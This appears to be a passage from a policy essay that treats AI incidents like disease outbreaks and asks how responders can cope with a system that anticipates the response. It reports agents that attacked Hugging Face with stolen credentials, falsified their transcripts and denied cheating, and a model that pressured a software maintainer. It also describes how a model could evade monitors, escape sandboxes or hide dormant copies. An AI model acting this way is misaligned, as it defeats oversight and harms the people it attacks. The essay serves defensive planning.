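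The network of AI institutes is the best place to start, because its members have the experts and some of the necessary access. They could take turns staffing a desk around the clock to receive alerts and ask every leading developer whether its systems are involved. The desk would need no power to punish anyone, and it could keep early notices confidential, as WHO generally does until it declares an emergency. National laws would have to require developers to search their records and answer within a day, because the institutes now depend on companies' goodwill.

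China is not a member of the network, and its companies make the best openly released models. Governments also find it harder to warn rivals, because admitting that they lost control of a model reveals what the model can do and invites blame for the damage.

A very short message that does not name the model or its developer would reduce this problem. It could describe what the system is doing and how to recognise it, and say whether the sender is trying to stop it. Rivals have set up channels for similar warnings before. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk centres for warnings about cyber incidents. Countries may not use an agreed channel honestly, but setting one up during an attack is much harder than doing so beforehand.

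The United States poses a different problem, because most leading developers are American and its government has turned away from the health system that would serve as the model. A treaty could take years and might not include the United States. The six companies that signed the White House accord could agree much sooner to answer one another's enquiries within 24 hours. Hugging Face would still need a way to put its question to all of them at once, and the American institute could provide that without a new law.

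## Responding to a system that can anticipate the response

The most serious objection to treating an AI incident like an outbreak is that the AI system may anticipate the response. Every step so far, from the first alarm to the warning sent abroad, assumes that only the responders have a plan. That is a safe assumption for a virus, but a capable AI system might recognise that someone is monitoring it and behave well until they stop. It might also leave a dormant copy of itself somewhere, alter the records that investigators rely on, or persuade them that nothing is wrong. Any step of the response could then fail without anyone noticing.

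### Selection and planning

Pathogens adapt to a public health response only by selection. Mutations produce many variants, the response eliminates most of them, and the survivors gradually become more common. Suppose one malaria parasite in 1,000 lacks the protein that a rapid test detects, and treatment after a positive test halves the spread of all the others. The ratio of undetectable to detectable parasites then doubles with each round of infections, and after ten rounds the test misses about half of all infections. Meanwhile, doctors have a chance to notice that patients with obvious malaria are testing negative.

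A system that plans can work out what a test looks for and avoid detection the first time, so responders may never see the early failures that would have warned them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also learned in a third way, by telling one another what had happened. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that volunteered for an experiment that might crash its virtual computer. It went silent, and within about ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test, whereas microbes learn nothing when one of them dies.

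| Step | How selection defeats it | How planning could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing signals | Variants that the test misses become common | The system behaves well while it suspects someone is watching |
| Confirming a case | Symptoms drift away from the case definition | The system supplies an innocent explanation |
| Tracing | Hardly at all, since a germ cannot reach the records | The system alters or deletes records |
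| Isolation | Infections that spread before symptoms gain an advantage | The system puts copies or stolen keys elsewhere beforehand |
| Declaring the incident over | Infections that can lie dormant outlast the wait | The system stays inactive until responders stop looking |
| Deciding what to do | Not at all | The system misleads the people in charge |

Dormancy is the hardest of these to rule out because a successful case would look the same as no case at all. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that puts the system back together when the news suggests that governments are relaxing their restrictions. The system would run very slowly, and it would first need access to a great many devices. Nobody has reported anything like this.

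### What the agents of 2026 did

The July agents read something like a response plan. The research paper behind ExploitGym gave them the idea that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they spent days trying to defeat an inspection that did not exist. This supports the objection, because a document about how people might catch them changed what they did. It also shows that a system can wrongly predict the response.

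At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some falsified part of the record. But they didn't alter their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Investigators could read about the tampering there.

The new message board of 8 July is weaker evidence of anticipation than it seems. The agent that started it did not know that other agents had set up a different board a few hours earlier, so agents had invented the same thing twice in one day. Nothing suggests that they were trying to get around the clean-up of 5 and 6 July. As before, many of them had impossible tasks and all of them shared a server, and they arrived at the same solution. A response that leaves such conditions in place can fail even if the system does not anticipate it.

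Later models may be harder to read. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring work were indeed weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives several of the results:

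- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes.
- When researchers told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning, recent models managed it better than older ones, though they still struggled over tens of thousands of words.
- OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching.

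Another test measured how often models escaped from a simulated sandbox, with a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. When a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64 per cent of Mythos 5.2's runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which is a good reason to use stronger sandboxes even if a model can eventually get out of them.

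In 96 per cent of runs in a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure is hard to interpret because the model was in fact being tested, and wondering about this does no harm if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. A system can use its suspicions to fool testers only if it is less suspicious during real work. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test 96 per cent of the time in ordinary use too, it would rarely judge it safe to misbehave.

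It is more useful to know how often suspecting a test changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity during audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts, treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, which would make audits too reassuring. It might also behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real people while describing them as simulated.

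Asking the model whether it misbehaved is unlikely to settle the question. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated in cybersecurity tests and that most did not admit it when asked. A contact tracer who got such unreliable answers would stop relying on interviews.

There is less evidence on whether an AI system could persuade responders. In July, Mythos 5 tried to pressure a software maintainer with fake accounts, but the maintainer refused. AI investigators may be easier to persuade, even unintentionally. One of the July agents had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model analysing the transcript for Wijk and colleagues failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents had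 approved the submission.

### How far the objection goes

Diseases can also escape the tests for them. Some malaria parasites lack the protein that the most common rapid tests detect, and Eritrea changed its national test in 2016 after finding many of these parasites. In 2006, Swedish doctors discovered a strain of chlamydia that two widely used tests missed. It had become common in counties that relied on those tests but was rarer in counties that used a third test.

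Using several different kinds of test therefore protects against selection, because a variant that escapes one will probably not escape the others. It should also protect against planning, though less well. A system could study every monitor, but it would have to evade them all at once, and the sandbox results suggest that complicated manoeuvres are easier to catch.

Patients can also anticipate the response, and some lie. In May 2020 an infected tutor in Incheon, South Korea, told contact tracers he was unemployed. Officials discovered the lie from his phone's location records and linked dozens of infections to him. Many people were afraid of what would happen if their names came out, so Seoul began offering anonymous tests that month, and more people came forward.

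Both remedies have an AI counterpart. Investigators can check a model's output against records the model cannot change, and developers can give agents a way to report what other agents are doing. In all the transcripts from the July attack, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting channel would take little effort to add, but because so few agents considered reporting, developers would also have to instruct agents to use it.

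A different reply is that the July agents were trying to get a test score and had no plan to survive. Their behaviour supports this. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent mistook the error message for a sign of overload and decided to wait for the service to recover. Agents also tried for days to predict when their virtual computers would restart, and were repeatedly wrong. Several agreed to experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

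Agents that were about to finish passed their notes to others with more time left, so the project could continue without any particular agent. An agent that falsifies its records to fool an automated scorer might also do so to fool a human scorer. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls focusing only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will soon be much more capable. She wants developers to work on the motives as well.

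### Agents that refused or stopped

Unlike a pathogen, an agent can decide to leave a target alone, and a few did. One of the July agents worked out that another had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, and decided to take no part. A second could delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, although it went on using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some private data, and asked the message board for consent. The agent that had found the credentials that started the attack vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the third agent dropped the plan.

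A clearer case is the Anthropic research model that stopped its attack on a company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the model had identified the cloud account it was in as unrelated to its task.

Responders can't rely on agents to stay out of an attack. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the July attack joined in, many despite recognising that it was outside their task. Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5 that knowing a target is real is not always enough to stop an agent either.

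Still, the refusals show that a system able to read the response plan can also follow it. Developers should state limits plainly and repeat them just before risky actions, since a reminder at that moment stopped Mythos 5 in most of Anthropic's replays. Instructions will fail with some agents, so developers also need a barrier as a backup.

### What other models of response offer

Computer security teams already expect an opponent who reacts. Gruetzemacher compares handling AI incidents with the standard cycle from NIST, the American standards institute: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. An outbreak response follows much the same order, but security teams often work in secret. They watch an intruder until they know which accounts and machines it controls, discuss it over channels the intruder cannot read, and then shut it out everywhere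 at once.

Watching intruders before removing them gives them time to do more harm. In 2016 the US Democratic National Committee hired a security company to deal with Russian hackers in its network. The company prepared quietly for about a month and removed them over a single weekend in June, but the hackers stole thousands of emails in late May, during the preparation. The July agents moved so fast that even a day of observation would have let them do much more harm. OpenAI also had little to gain from watching, because it could stop every agent without knowing where each one was. Covert observation makes more sense for escaped copies, where shutting down one might warn the others.

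Counter-intelligence starts from the possibility that the opponent is already inside and looks loyal. In the late 1980s the FBI asked Robert Hanssen, an agent who was secretly spying for the Soviets, to study how Soviet intelligence might have penetrated the bureau. Investigators who ask a model to review transcripts of its own misconduct take a similar risk. They could reduce it by adding a reviewer model from another company and by planting transcripts whose correct interpretation they already know.

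Counter-intelligence officers also use deception. Responders who feared a dormant copy could announce that restrictions had ended before lifting them, and watch for any copy that became active. They could also post false instructions on an agents' message board, though this might not work for long. By 13 July some agents were worried about impersonation and had begun signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published keys for checking signatures, though at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

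A government that faked an all-clear would be lying to its own public, and people might not believe the next all-clear. Suspicion can also do more damage than a spy does. The CIA's long search for a Soviet mole in the 1960s and 1970s ruined the careers of loyal officers and never proved that the mole existed. Investigators who refused all help from AI would have had to read more than 70,000 messages and files themselves.

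Counter-terrorism police also have experience in deciding when to stop watching and intervene. In 2006 British police were following a group that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. The police wanted more evidence, but an arrest in Pakistan might have alerted the plotters, so they arrested the group that night. An AI response team could decide in advance which events end the observation, such as an attempt to copy weights or to enter a hospital's network.

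Terrorism law gives less protection than quarantine law to people who have done nothing wrong. Someone under a quarantine order knows about it and can go to court, whereas someone under secret surveillance usually can't. Secrecy also prevents other possible victims from being warned. An open response is therefore the better default, with covert methods reserved for a system that shows signs of deceiving people or has copies outside its developer's control.

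Openness might even deter a takeover attempt. Gruetzemacher argues that a hostile system would be less likely to try one if it knew that governments could contain it. That may be right, but the July agents believed that someone would inspect their work and responded by trying to defeat the inspection.

### Would it work if the system knew?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Planners can similarly ask whether a response measure would still work if the system knew about it. They should assume it does, because AI companies train their models on public text and agents can look things up.

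| Measure | If the system knows about it | What a planner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a quiet period | Fails, because the system can wait longer | Account for every copy before lifting restrictions |
| Interviewing the model | Fails if the model wants to mislead | Check its answers against independent records |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Weakens, because the model can write less | Monitor actions and network traffic too |
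| Decoy servers | Weaken, because the system can avoid them | Change them often and make them resemble real targets |
| Keeping logs where the system cannot write | Holds for whatever the logs record | Test whether an agent can reach or bypass them |
| Replacing every stolen password and key | Holds, unless the system can make new ones | Replace the means of making them first |
| Switching off the machines | Holds for the copies on them | Give no warning, so that the system has no time to make more |
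| Stating clear limits | Can work only if the system knows | Put a barrier behind them |

Measures that fail the check can still be worth using, since many systems will not try to evade them. But a plan should not depend on them alone, and responders should keep the details away from any computer the agents can read.

A developer can also run the check as an experiment. In a sealed simulation, one group of agents tries to get past a measure without having seen the plan, and another group tries after reading all of it. If 10 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second succeed, the measure hardly depends on secrecy, but if the second figure is 80 per cent, it depends almost entirely on secrecy. The test is better at exposing a weak measure than at proving that a measure is strong, because a model might fail on purpose so that a weakness goes unfixed.
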